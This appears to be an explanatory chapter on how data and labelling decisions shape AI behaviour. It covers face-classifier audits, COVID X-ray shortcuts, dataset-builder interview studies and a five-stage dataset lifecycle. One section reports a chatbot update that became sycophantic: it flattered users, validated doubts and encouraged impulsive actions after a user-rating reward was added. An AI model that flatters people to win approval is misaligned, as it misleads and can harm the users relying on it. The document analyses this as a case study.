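Face++ classified the gender of darker and lighter men equally well, which doesn't fit a general shortage of darker-skinned faces in its training data. The company may have had plenty of darker-skinned men and few darker-skinned women. But it also had to choose how high a face's score must be for the product to label it male, and a low threshold would mean fewer errors on men and more on women, whatever the training data contained. Such a threshold could explain why Face++ misclassified 21.3% of women and 0.7%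 of men. It wouldn't by itself explain why darker women were misclassified so much more often than lighter women, since the threshold was presumably the same for both. An outsider who can't see the scores or change the threshold can't tell how much each cause contributed.

All three companies released new versions within seven months of hearing about the results. A follow-up audit in August 2018 used the same portraits, which the companies had not been given. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that the original audit prompted the improvement, although nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017.

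The improvement fits the theory that the training data was at fault, but doesn't prove it. Microsoft expanded and revised its training data, started collecting more photographs with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. Any of these changes could have produced much of the gain.

The companies' own tests could also be misleading. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the benchmark, while the follow-up audit found 17.0%. IBM had counted only predictions its software made with at least 99% confidence, a rule that likely leaves out the photographs that are hard to classify.

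### X-rays from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of studies presented models that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) investigated what such models had learned. X-rays of the new disease were scarce, and the models' developers had taken positive images from one collection and negative images from another.

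A model trained on such data can succeed without learning anything about the disease. If every positive image comes from collection A and every negative image from collection B, a model that recognises the collection receives the same penalty in training as one that recognises the disease. Developers can sometimes break a misleading link by giving extra weight to the exceptions. If 1% of the positive images came from collection B, for example, they could count each of those images 99 times. This is impossible when there are no exceptions, and Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that the usual corrections fail when disease and data source coincide perfectly.

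The researchers trained their own models on data assembled to match the published approach. Because the same instructions can produce different models, they made slight variations on a representative design and audited hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The models did well on unseen images from the original collections, but their accuracy halved on images from a different source, meant to represent new hospitals.

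That drop alone isn't enough to identify the cause, because new hospitals may also have different patients and equipment. The team therefore used saliency maps, which highlight the most influential areas of an image, and other methods to find out what affected the predictions. The models often relied on the corners of the image, text, the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, or the patient's position, sometimes along with the lungs and sometimes in place of them. Together with the drop in accuracy, this is good evidence that the models had learned to recognise the collections. The result also fits the test suggested by D'Amour and colleagues' work, in which the data are the likely cause when many versions of a model fail in the same way.

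Some shortcuts are harder to classify as mistakes. DeGrave gives the example of a model that estimates a patient's age from the X-ray and predicts COVID-19 more often for older patients, who are more likely to have it. This could improve the model's accuracy in some hospitals. But a doctor who already knows the patient's age and thinks the prediction is based on signs of disease in the lungs would count age twice.

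The team took both kinds of image in their second dataset from the same region and expected fewer shortcuts, but the new models' performance also fell on outside images. One possible reason is that hospitals may X-ray very ill patients in bed and healthier ones standing up, so a patient's position still predicts the label within one region. The audit therefore gives much stronger evidence of what was wrong with the original dataset than of what a good one would look like.

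These were mostly research models. The Allen School reports that several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but that it was unclear whether they used it to treat patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors had a laboratory test. The researchers audited a model-building method that others had published, which helped because they could follow it themselves.

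### User ratings and flattery

For a chatbot, the important data decision may be whose approval to reward. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

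OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up is only a proxy label for helpfulness, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that helps them.

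An invented example shows how the balance can tip. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are

honest: 0.8 − 0.2w
flattering: 0.5 + 0.4w

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.5. Suppose two changes would each raise w from 0 to 0.3. A developer who tests either one alone sees the honest answer score higher, 0.74 to 0.62. If both are made and their effects add up, w becomes 0.6 and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68. OpenAI likewise reports that each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately.

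OpenAI's tests before release also looked good, though none was specifically for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had used as a reward. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test of approval, just as the swearing detector did well on test comments labelled by the same annotators. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

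The return to the old version is good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy. It is weaker evidence that the user ratings were responsible, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI reversed everything at once. The experiments on preference labels found that the treatment of people's ratings can change a model's behaviour, which makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. But OpenAI called that explanation an "early assessment", and neither account describes a model trained with the same update without the user ratings.

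### Goblins in the training data

OpenAI described a less serious case in 2026, with more direct evidence of the cause. Beginning with GPT-5.1, its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins rose by 175% after that model's release. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses, a strong hint that the cause was connected to that personality.

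Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that OpenAI found one of its reward signals scored answers containing creature words higher than otherwise similar answers without them. This comparison is much more specific than anything OpenAI published about the sycophancy episode, because it isolates what the signal rewarded. It doesn't measure how much of the model's habit of using creature words came from this signal, which would take another training run.

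The creatures had also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's explanation is that its models' answers can become training examples for later models, so a rewarded habit can feed back into the data. *Where the goblins came from* describes a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data that found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

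The company withdrew the personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often after the personality was withdrawn. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Removing a faulty reward signal does not remove the text already written by earlier models that were trained with it.

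### Seeing the data and seeing only the outputs

An auditor who sees only a system's outputs can establish how often it fails and for whom. Well-chosen test cases can also rule out some explanations, as the South African portraits did for photograph quality. But many causes can produce the same error rates. A face classifier might do badly on darker-skinned women because its training data contained few of them, because annotators mislabelled them, because developers pruned too many weights, or because someone chose a poor threshold. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, explain that several causal explanations can usually account for the same observations, so researchers need experiments or knowledge from elsewhere to choose between them.

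Obermeyer and colleagues write that researchers "can only guess" at the causes of a system's disparities without access to its training data, objective and method. They got around the maker's secrecy by working with one of its customers, a hospital that held the inputs, the scores and the patients' medical records. They didn't contact the maker until they had finished. They still didn't have the national dataset behind the original tool, so they trained substitute models on the hospital's records. This left some doubt about whether the results applied to the real product, but the maker's own replication largely removed that doubt.

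Other customers could run similar audits. If the forum's owners bought a tool for detecting abuse, they would have every comment, every score and their moderators' decisions. They could have people relabel a sample of comments and check whether equal scores mean equally abusive comments in different dialects. If they also trained a small model on two sets of labels, they could learn whether the choice of label was a likely cause of any difference. They wouldn't need the seller's permission for the first check, and probably wouldn't need it for the second.

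Access to the data doesn't guarantee a strong conclusion, though. OpenAI had its own data, reward signals and models, but the published evidence about GPT-4o doesn't separate the effect of user ratings from the effects of the other changes, and outsiders can't check the explanation. DeGrave and colleagues had no inside access to a company, yet they learned more about why their models failed because they could rebuild the models and examine them closely. Finding the cause depends most on being able to change one decision, keep everything else the same and train again.

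Outsiders can audit a system's outputs without the company's cooperation, test several competitors at once, and repeat the same test after the companies say they have fixed the problem. Such audits exposed a serious failure in three commercial products and later confirmed that it had shrunk. To find out how much of the improvement came from the new photographs, Microsoft would have needed one more training run, with the old classifier design and the new data.

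## Studies of how datasets are made and documented

Audits can reveal bad decisions about data, but they seldom show how those decisions were made. To find out, researchers have interviewed people who build datasets, watched them work and checked their documentation.

### Data cascades

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for uses where mistakes can hurt someone, such as detecting cancer, predicting landslides or assessing loans. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana or Uganda. The interviews took place in mid-2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each.

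The researchers, who worked at Google, looked for data cascades, in which a problem with the data sets off further problems that often surface much later. They found at least one in 92% of the interviews and two or more in 45.3%. They grouped the causes under four headings:

| Trigger | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world differs from the training data | 54.7% | Bad weather moves a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
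| Developers know too little about the subject | 43.4% | A model learns from past insurance decisions, 10% to 15% of which were wrong |
| People who collect the data have other priorities | 32.1% | Field staff leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Organisations don't document data for each other | 20.8% | Collaborators change a data format, and a medical robotics team loses four months of data |

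In one cascade, a team in India built and deployed a model to predict where poachers would strike. Wildlife patrollers said the predicted locations were wrong. The developers went through the problem with them and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The patrollers were already short of people, so following the model could have led them to watch some areas too closely while poachers moved to others.

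A test set drawn from the same records would have lacked the same attacks, so the model could still have scored well on it. The patrollers already had the necessary knowledge, but the team asked them about the predictions only after deployment. Sambasivan and colleagues found that such late consultation was common, and that developers mostly used experts to collect data or to help after something had gone wrong.

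Cascades that originated in the physical world took the longest to appear, up to two or three years. Many began with training data that was too clean. For example, some models for detecting eye disease were trained on spotless images and failed on real ones with specks of dust. A few teams added noisy images to their training data to prevent this.

Conflicting priorities were a problem for 8 of the 14 interviewees in Africa and 2 of the 16 in the United States. The groups are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that American teams mostly used existing data, while most of the African and Indian teams had to collect their own, often through nurses, farmers or patrollers who already had full-time jobs. One health worker in India stopped making an effort because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month whether the data was good or bad. High payments, however, sometimes led people to collect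 too much of one kind of data.

The 92% figure is the share of interviewees who described at least one data cascade, not the share of AI projects that go wrong because of data. The researchers recruited people partly through their own contacts, asked them at length about data problems, and decided from the transcripts what counted as a cascade. An interviewer who spent 75 minutes asking programmers about bugs would probably hear about at least one from nearly everybody. The study also has no comparable figure for projects that failed because of a poor model or because nobody wanted the product.

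The individual stories are better evidence. The patrollers' complaint led the poaching team to a specific gap in the data, and the gap explains the bad predictions well. But Sambasivan and colleagues don't report retraining the model with the missing attacks, so it's unclear how much the predictions would have improved. They also conclude that teams could have avoided most cascades by stepping in earlier. This is plausible, but it relies on hindsight, because the researchers didn't compare similar projects with and without early intervention.

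### Making it up along the way

The teams in that study were mostly building datasets for their own products. For *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed people whose datasets many others use. They contacted 47 creators in 2022, and 18 agreed to talk. Their datasets included Common Crawl, C4 and LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and captions from the web.

Even these creators had few established methods to follow. One who worked on WorldStrat, a collection of satellite images, said there were "no real guidelines" for problems that all of them faced, such as how to get good data, represent different groups, or check for privacy and copyright violations. They came up with their own solutions, often with little money or computing power. Some datasets were too large to check thoroughly. Some creators didn't think of themselves as dataset specialists and saw the work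 as a dull but necessary step before building a model.

Making a dataset of people assembling IKEA furniture involved both careful planning and improvisation. The team filmed in five places, with several kinds of furniture and several people in each, so that a model couldn't identify the activity from the room, a precaution the COVID-19 X-ray datasets lacked. But the team recruited mostly students from its own computer science department, and only a quarter of the participants were women. It wanted a better balance but didn't have the resources to keep recruiting.

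Orr and Crawford report that an off-the-shelf program for estimating body poses did worse on the women in the dataset than on the men, and they describe this as a consequence of the imbalance. However, the program was trained on other datasets, so the shortage of women in this one can't have caused its errors. The team itself suspected that the program's training data had too little variety in clothing, such as the headscarves some participants wore. The shortage would matter for models trained on the IKEA data, and it also makes the measured gap less certain, because an error rate based on fewer women is less reliable.

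The creators recommend planning for variety, breaking the finished dataset down by different characteristics, and publishing the results even when they are unflattering. They also recommend telling users what the dataset is unsuitable for, and considering consent and privacy. Several stressed looking at the data by hand. A WorldStrat creator who did so noticed black bars across some images and traced them to a mismatch between two coordinate systems. This advice comes from experience, including failures, but nobody has tested whether following it leads to better models. The 18 creators who agreed to talk may also care more about these questions than the 29 who didn't.

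Teams working with large language models still improvise when they make datasets. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team building a chatbot to advise university instructors on teaching. The developers wanted to record real consultations with teaching experts, both to train the model and to judge its answers. They found that recording could change the conversations and damage the trust those conversations depended on. Time and scheduling limited them to four participants, and people talking face to face didn't sound much like people using a chatbot.

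The developers therefore built a simulated instructor that asked questions, and collected the experts' replies in a chat window. They were reassured when an automated evaluation rated the simulated instructor's dialogue good to excellent. This may have been a sensible compromise, but it meant that the dataset contained experts' replies to a simulated instructor whose realism had also been assessed by a program. Someone who saw only the finished conversations could not tell why they took this form.

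### What the documentation leaves out

Good records could preserve that kind of information, and they can also save a dataset. Two of the people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed took detailed field notes while collecting data in a Nordic sea. A note of when the team had stopped for lunch later helped them diagnose a fault and keep much of their data.

In 2024, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, examined how well dataset makers record their decisions. They borrowed standards from data curation, a field related to archives and libraries whose practitioners look after data so that other people can use it later. Their rubric has 19 criteria:

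| Group | What the documentation should cover |
|---|---|
| Scope | Purpose; requirements, including a plan for creating the dataset |
| Ethics and reflection | Ethics; the makers' expertise; their perspective and context; environmental footprint |
| Stages of the work | Collection; processing; annotation |
| Quality | Suitability; representativeness; authenticity; reliability; integrity; a structured document |
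| Later use | Whether others can find, access, combine and reuse the data |

Each criterion has a minimum standard, which a dataset passes or fails, and a standard of excellence, which it meets fully, partly or not at all. The researchers applied the rubric to 25 randomly chosen datasets from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that has a separate track for datasets.

Six of the 25 datasets had no structured document such as a datasheet, which answers standard questions about a dataset. The other 19 had documents with gaps. Some makers left out essential details when they altered the standard template, and others gave information that was ambiguous or impossible to verify. The researchers also single out environmental footprint as a priority for improvement. Makers often acknowledged their datasets' limitations, but without addressing authenticity, reliability or integrity. These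 results are probably better than average, because people who submit to a datasets track presumably take more care over their datasets than most.

The raters often disagreed about whether a document met the standard. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement ranged from 0.45 to 0.89 across the datasets. Three raters scored the same dataset "none", "partial" and "full" for reliability. In data curation, a dataset is reliable if it accurately represents the facts it describes. The rater who chose "full" seems to have used the word as an engineer would, and gave that score because the makers had a maintenance plan and a permanent link.

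The researchers clarified the rubric after each round, and the share of ratings on which raters disagreed fell from 32% in the training round to 7% in the last. They acknowledge that the raters may just have become more practised. In the final evaluations, the raters also read each other's comments and could change their ratings, which may have contributed to the fall. A new group using the finished rubric might therefore agree much less often.

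Conferences could use something like this when they decide which datasets to accept. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) notes that the major conferences have no standard, measurable criteria for data quality. It proposes its own rubric, which its creators applied by hand to 100 papers from the same NeurIPS track. However, a rubric for documentation measures only what the makers wrote, so a team could score well by describing a badly skewed sample in full detail, while a careful team that kept no records would fail.

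Companies that build large language models publish less about their data than these academic teams. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that many recent technical reports follow the standard templates but describe data filtering only in general terms. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, covers the removal of harmful text in one short paragraph that mentions rules and classifiers. Most developers don't release the filtering code or its results. Longpre and colleagues' experiments showed that moving a filter's threshold can change a model's scores, so outsiders would need these details to explain a model's behaviour.

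Reports on post-training can be just as unclear. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons between answers for Llama 2 and reported that skilled content managers reviewed annotations by hand. But *Decoding Alignment* (2025) points out that this statement seems to refer only to the example answers, so readers can't tell whether anyone reviewed the comparisons. For Llama 4, Meta mentions using classifiers based on language models to help select good prompts and responses. These gaps show that companies don't publish their decisions, but they may still have good internal records.

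### How much data anyone reads

In *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten people at Google who worked with data for language models. All ten checked data by looking through a handful of examples in a spreadsheet. One read the first ten examples and then perhaps some from the middle. Most also wrote their own code to analyse the data.

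Everyone considered data quality a major challenge, but they disagreed on what it was. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes the same problem across the field, and recommends that dataset makers state which values and properties they are filtering for. Without such a definition, two people can read the same examples and reach opposite conclusions about their quality.

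The division of labour made it easier for problems to get through. One person who worked on models said they assumed the data team had fixed everything, and looked at the data only if the trained model seemed wrong. Another described datasets assembled from parts that various teams had contributed, which nobody really reviewed because it wasn't possible. Waiting for surprising output can catch obvious faults, but not faults that also affect the test, as in the forum's swearing detector.

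Pretraining datasets are too large for anyone to read in full. They now contain trillions of tokens, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 17,000 years to read one trillion tokens.

But finding a common fault doesn't require reading everything. If a fault affects a share f of the examples, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen examples is

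1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects 20% of examples, a random sample of ten will include it 89% of the time. If it affects 1%, a sample of ten will include it only about 10% of the time, while a sample of 300 will include it 95% of the time. These probabilities don't depend on the size of the dataset, so 300 random examples are as informative about a trillion documents as about a million. A person could read 300 short examples in an afternoon. The first ten rows of a spreadsheet are a much worse check, because there are so few of them and neighbouring rows often come from the same source.

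Reading random examples is still a poor way to find rare problems. To find with the same confidence a fault that affects one example in 10,000, a reader would have to read about 30,000 examples, and would also have to recognise the fault. Even rare faults can matter, as the mislabelled photographs in the datamodels experiments showed. To find them, developers need automatic checks or a good guess about where to look.

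Text written by language models has added to the data that people are supposed to check. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 19 generative AI developers and 10 responsible AI experts, from 14 American organisations. The developers used models to write training examples, invent test questions and grade answers. Their most common check on the results was what they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing".

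This did catch some faults. One developer wanted a model to play users from many different cultures, to test another model for stereotypes, and found that every response was about tacos. A single example mentioning Mexican food had got into the instructions and was overriding the rest. Because the fault affected every response, reading almost any of them would have revealed it. Another developer had a model generate synonyms to vary some test prompts. For "red", it offered words for blood as well as colours. The developer realised that other words could have taken on political or racist meanings in the same way, and didn't know whether any had.

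Some other checks were weak. One team kept examples that the model itself was confident about, and recognised that this was circular. Developers also tended to choose whichever model was newest or easiest to get, without comparing models systematically. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that the choice of model deserves more attention.

Checking was limited partly because of deadlines. One developer said that people didn't want to validate the data because everything was so urgent, and hoped to deal with any problems later if there was time. The data cascades that Sambasivan and colleagues described typically began this way, although Kapania and colleagues didn't follow these projects to see whether the problems came back.

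All of these interviews took place by August 2024, and many of the people interviewed would now have better tools. Language models can check far more examples than a person can, as the agents in *CuratorMAS* did. But someone still has to decide what counts as a fault, and a model checking another model's text may miss the same faults the other model would.

Besides reading the data, a few of the developers asked doctors or other specialists to judge samples, and trained models on small synthetic datasets to see how performance changed. Only training models measures how the data affects them, and it can reveal a harmful dataset even when every example looks fine.

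## The five-stage dataset development lifecycle

Most of the dataset makers in these interviews improvised, and many published datasets have gaps in their documentation. Hutchinson and colleagues, who worked at Google, proposed that dataset makers adopt a process from software engineering instead. A team would develop its dataset in stages, write a document at each stage, and name a person responsible for each document.

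### The argument for stages

The argument has four premises:

1. Datasets are infrastructure, because people build other systems on top of them.
2. Building infrastructure is engineering, so people should judge a dataset by how well it serves its purpose.
3. Nobody can hold dataset makers accountable without a record of what they decided and why.
4. Software engineers already write documents that record such decisions.

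Hutchinson and colleagues conclude that dataset makers should adapt those documents.

The first premise helps explain why problems with datasets go unnoticed. People rarely think about a computer network until it fails, and they don't credit it when a product succeeds.

The second depends on the difference between scientists, who want to know whether something is true, and engineers, who want to know how to achieve a goal. No collection of abusive comments is correct for every purpose, so the forum's owners can judge theirs only by whether it helps their moderators. A dataset also resembles the simplified models engineers use to test a design before building it. Such models always leave something out, so Hutchinson and colleagues borrow advice written for engineers and recommend treating a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent".

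Accountability, in the third premise, means that people have to answer for outcomes. The people responsible share information, others discuss it and ask for more, and those others can then impose consequences. Hutchinson and colleagues deal mainly with the first step and acknowledge that records alone aren't enough. But accountability is difficult without records when many people work on a dataset. If one person picks the sources, another writes the instructions and a contractor hires the annotators, each can plausibly say that a bad label was somebody else's fault. All three can also blame "biased data" without acknowledging that people chose it.

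The fourth premise leads to the following scheme. The last column lists the mistake that each document should help a team avoid.

| Stage | Main question | Document | People | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Who needs data, and what for? | Requirements specification | Owner, stakeholders, reviewer | Collecting data before anyone agrees on its purpose |
| Design | Will an existing dataset do? If not, how will the team make one? | Design document | Owner, subject experts, reviewer | Leaving out assumptions and rejected options |
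| Implementation | How did the team carry out the design, and why that way? | Diary | Owner, people who create and label the data | Recording what changed but not why |
| Testing | Does the dataset meet its requirements, and is it safe to use? | Testing report | Data scientist, adversarial tester | Assuming that the data is sound |
| Maintenance | How will somebody find and fix errors and outdated data? | Maintenance plan | Maintainer, funder, people who report errors or dispute the data | Paying for creation but not for upkeep |

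### The forum's records

**Requirements.** The owner of this document talks to the stakeholders, meaning the people who will use the dataset and those whom its uses will affect. They settle what the data is for, who will make decisions with it and about whom. The template that Hutchinson and colleagues provide also has space for uses the dataset is *not* meant for, and for two or three made-up examples of what a record should look like. The forum's entry might read:

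> Purpose: rank comments so that moderators see likely abuse first. Do not use the dataset for automatic deletion.
> R1. The label records whether a comment breaks the forum's rule against abuse, not whether it contains rude words.
> R2. Labels match the head moderator's verdict at least 85% of the time. Check this on comments that at least one annotator called abusive, because the rest are nearly all harmless and would hide mistakes.
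> R3. The dataset contains at least 1,000 abusive comments.

Teams often want to skip this stage and start collecting data. Stakeholders may also refuse to put their requirements in writing, or may write them to fit a dataset they already have.

Requirements come before design because they set the goal, while the design is a plan for reaching it. In an example from Hutchinson and colleagues, the requirement is that a program return a sorted list, and the choice of sorting method is part of the design. A team that begins with the design tends to base its goal on the most convenient data. Insurance claims, for example, include costs that a team can readily use as a label, but a team that has first written "find the patients who are most ill" has a reason to ask whether cost measures illness. Written requirements also give testers a standard that wasn't tailored to the finished dataset.

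**Design.** The team first looks for an existing dataset, since there is usually no good reason to build a new one if an old one meets the requirements. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) offers a method for this comparison, with a model of common data requirements against which a team can assess the candidates. If none will do, the design document sets out how to build one, which assumptions the plan makes, and which alternatives the team rejected:

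> We rejected two public datasets because their annotators saw tweets without the conversation around them. We will label 5,000 random comments and 5,000 that members reported, because random comments alone would contain too little abuse. We assume that a quarter of the reported comments are abusive, which gives about 1,250 abusive comments. Annotators will see the three comments before each one they label.

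The design template also has a field for acceptable and unacceptable correlations. The creators of the COVID-19 X-ray datasets might have used it to record that the diagnosis must not correlate with the source of the image.

**Implementation.** Once work begins, the plan meets surprises. Computer logs usually show what the team did about them, but not why, so Hutchinson and colleagues compare the diary to the comments that programmers leave in their code. A team could also use issue-tracking software that blocks a change until somebody justifies it. The forum's diary might include:

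> 12 March. We expected 125 of the first 500 reported comments to be abusive, but only 70 were. Members also report spam. At this rate we would miss R3, so we removed everything our spam filter had caught and drew replacements. We may lose some abuse posted by spammers.

**Testing.** In requirements testing, the team checks each requirement and ideally gets a clear pass or fail. Some of the evidence, such as signed consent forms, may come from outside the data. In adversarial testing, somebody looks for harms that the requirements didn't anticipate, such as a leak of private information, a stereotype, or a way to misuse the data. A dataset can therefore pass every requirements test and still fail adversarial testing.

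> The dataset passes R2, with 890 of 1,000 labels matching the head moderator's verdict, and R3, with 1,180 abusive comments. The adversarial test, shown below, breaks the R2 result down by forum section.

The template for this report also lists the requirements that nobody tested and the reasons why, and the tester has to confirm that someone still needs the data.

**Maintenance.** After release, somebody has to correct errors, keep the dataset up to date, and deal with small problems before they grow. Few people want this work, and funders pay more readily for new datasets than for the upkeep of old ones. Hutchinson and colleagues think a team shouldn't create a dataset if it can neither pay for the upkeep nor accept the risks of neglecting it.

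> The head moderator owns the dataset and has a budget of 20 hours a quarter. Each quarter, annotators label 200 newly reported comments and we repeat the R2 check. Members can ask us to remove their comments. We log each removal and leave the comment out of the next training run. We delete the dataset when the forum stops using the detector.

The last two promises are realistic only if the forum keeps the dataset to itself, because nobody can recall every copy of a shared dataset.

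### A test that reopens the requirements

The forum's dataset passed R2 with an overall match rate of 89%. The adversarial tester then breaks the figure down:

| Section | Comments checked | Labels that match | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 200 | 122 | 61% |
| All others | 800 | 768 | 96% |

Regulars in the gaming section insult each other as a joke. Before anyone pays to retrain the annotators and have them relabel those comments, the tester asks a second moderator to judge the same 200 comments independently. The second moderator agrees with the head moderator on only 124 of them, or 62%. That is about as often as the annotators do, so more training probably won't help. The fault is in R1, because the label is supposed to record whether a comment breaks the forum's rule, and the rule doesn't cover joking insults.

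Only the owners can settle this. They change R1 so that an insult counts as abuse unless its target joins in the joke. Annotators now need to see the replies to a comment as well as what came before it, so the design has to change too, and the gaming comments need new labels. But the detector will score comments before anyone has replied, so it can only estimate how likely the target is to take an insult as a joke. The owners also change R2 to require a match rate of 85% in every section.

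Hutchinson and colleagues write that when a tester struggles to get a clear pass or fail, the requirement may be unclear. This is one reason they draw the lifecycle as a cycle. The other reasons are that stakeholders change their goals, assumptions turn out to be false, better options appear, and the world the data describes changes. Faults can also take years to find. Researchers built ImageNet in the late 2000s, and some of its problems became known only in 2019.

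### Datasheets

The datasheet, the best-known document for datasets, is older than the lifecycle. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Its questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Dataset makers have to say, for example, how much they paid crowdworkers, whether they kept the raw data, and whether there are tasks the dataset should not be used for.

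Gebru and colleagues recommend reading all of a datasheet's questions before collecting any data and answering each group during the relevant stage, rather than filling in the datasheet at the end. A team can then change its plans if a question exposes a problem. A datasheet differs from the lifecycle documents mainly in its purpose, which is to describe the dataset so that other people can decide whether to use it. Gebru and colleagues don't intend it to track versions, trace where each piece of data came from, or prove that the dataset contains what its makers say.

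The forum's datasheet would state that half the comments came from members' reports and that the team had removed spam. That is enough for another forum to decide whether to reuse the data. If the detector later misses abuse in spam messages, an investigator could learn from the diary that the team decided on 12 March to remove spam to meet a target for abusive comments, and that it knew of the risk. A datasheet could include all this, but its questions don't cover failed expectations or rejected plans.

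Gebru and colleagues developed the questions over about a year and tested them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were in a separate section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. They also reworded questions that encouraged yes-or-no answers. Whoever writes the forum's requirements could also avoid such questions, because a team can answer yes to "Have you considered fairness?" without having done anything about it.

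### Later lifecycles for competitions and cars

In *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024) adapt the lifecycle for datasets that outsiders will use, such as those for machine learning competitions. They combine maintenance with distribution, which covers where the data is stored, who can access it and under what licence. They also separate internal documentation from a public version that leaves out sensitive details. In a small project, one person can fill several of the roles.

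Egele and colleagues' most useful addition is to bring models into the process early. They expect a dataset to end up useless if nobody can assess it on an actual learning task, so the team chooses some simple models and measures of success at the requirements stage and later uses them to judge the data. This corrects a weakness in the comparison with software, since a dataset can't be run like code to see what it does. Hutchinson and colleagues mention tests that involve training a model but put less weight on them.

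Egele and colleagues also recommend running through the whole cycle quickly at the start. They give the example of a team that surveys people online but forgets to ask permission to use their answers, so it can't use any of the data. A trial with ten people could reveal the mistake while it is still easy to fix. On the forum, a pilot with 100 disputed comments, 20 of them from the gaming section, would have produced about eight mismatches in that section and three in all the others combined, which is probably enough to make somebody look more closely.

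Carmakers need stricter proof, so Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, follow ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. The specification arranges the stages in a V. The team works down one side from requirements through design to implementation, then up the other through verification, which tests whether the dataset meets its written requirements, and validation, which tests whether it suits its intended use. Each dataset requirement has a number and a link to the safety requirement it serves, so an engineer who changes one can see what else is affected.

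One example requirement is that a dataset contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so a dataset of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have annotations. Another allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden, and testers try values around the limit, such as 69.9%, 70.0% and 70.1%. These tests are clear and easy to automate, but they establish little about safety. Ten thousand annotated photographs of one street on one afternoon would pass the first test, and a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would pass the second, even though real pedestrians step out from behind parked vans.

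After interviewing data scientists, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) had already warned against the first kind of requirement in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*. One interviewee pointed out that machine learning can't help with a disease if the data contains only one case of it. Vogelsang and Borg therefore suggest specifying how varied the examples must be instead of how many there are. R3 on the forum has the same flaw, because 1,000 abusive comments could all come from one quarrel.

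Abbaspour and colleagues recommend a safety analysis during the requirements, design and implementation stages to find missing requirements. In one method, experts combine each part of the dataset with words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". With "no", they might notice that the data has no pedestrians at night. The forum's team could ask what would happen with *no* comments from new members, *less* irony than usual, or the *wrong* label on a slur that a group uses about itself. This method depends on the experts' imagination and takes a lot of work. A second method starts from an accident and traces its possible causes back to the data, so it only works for accidents that somebody has already thought of.

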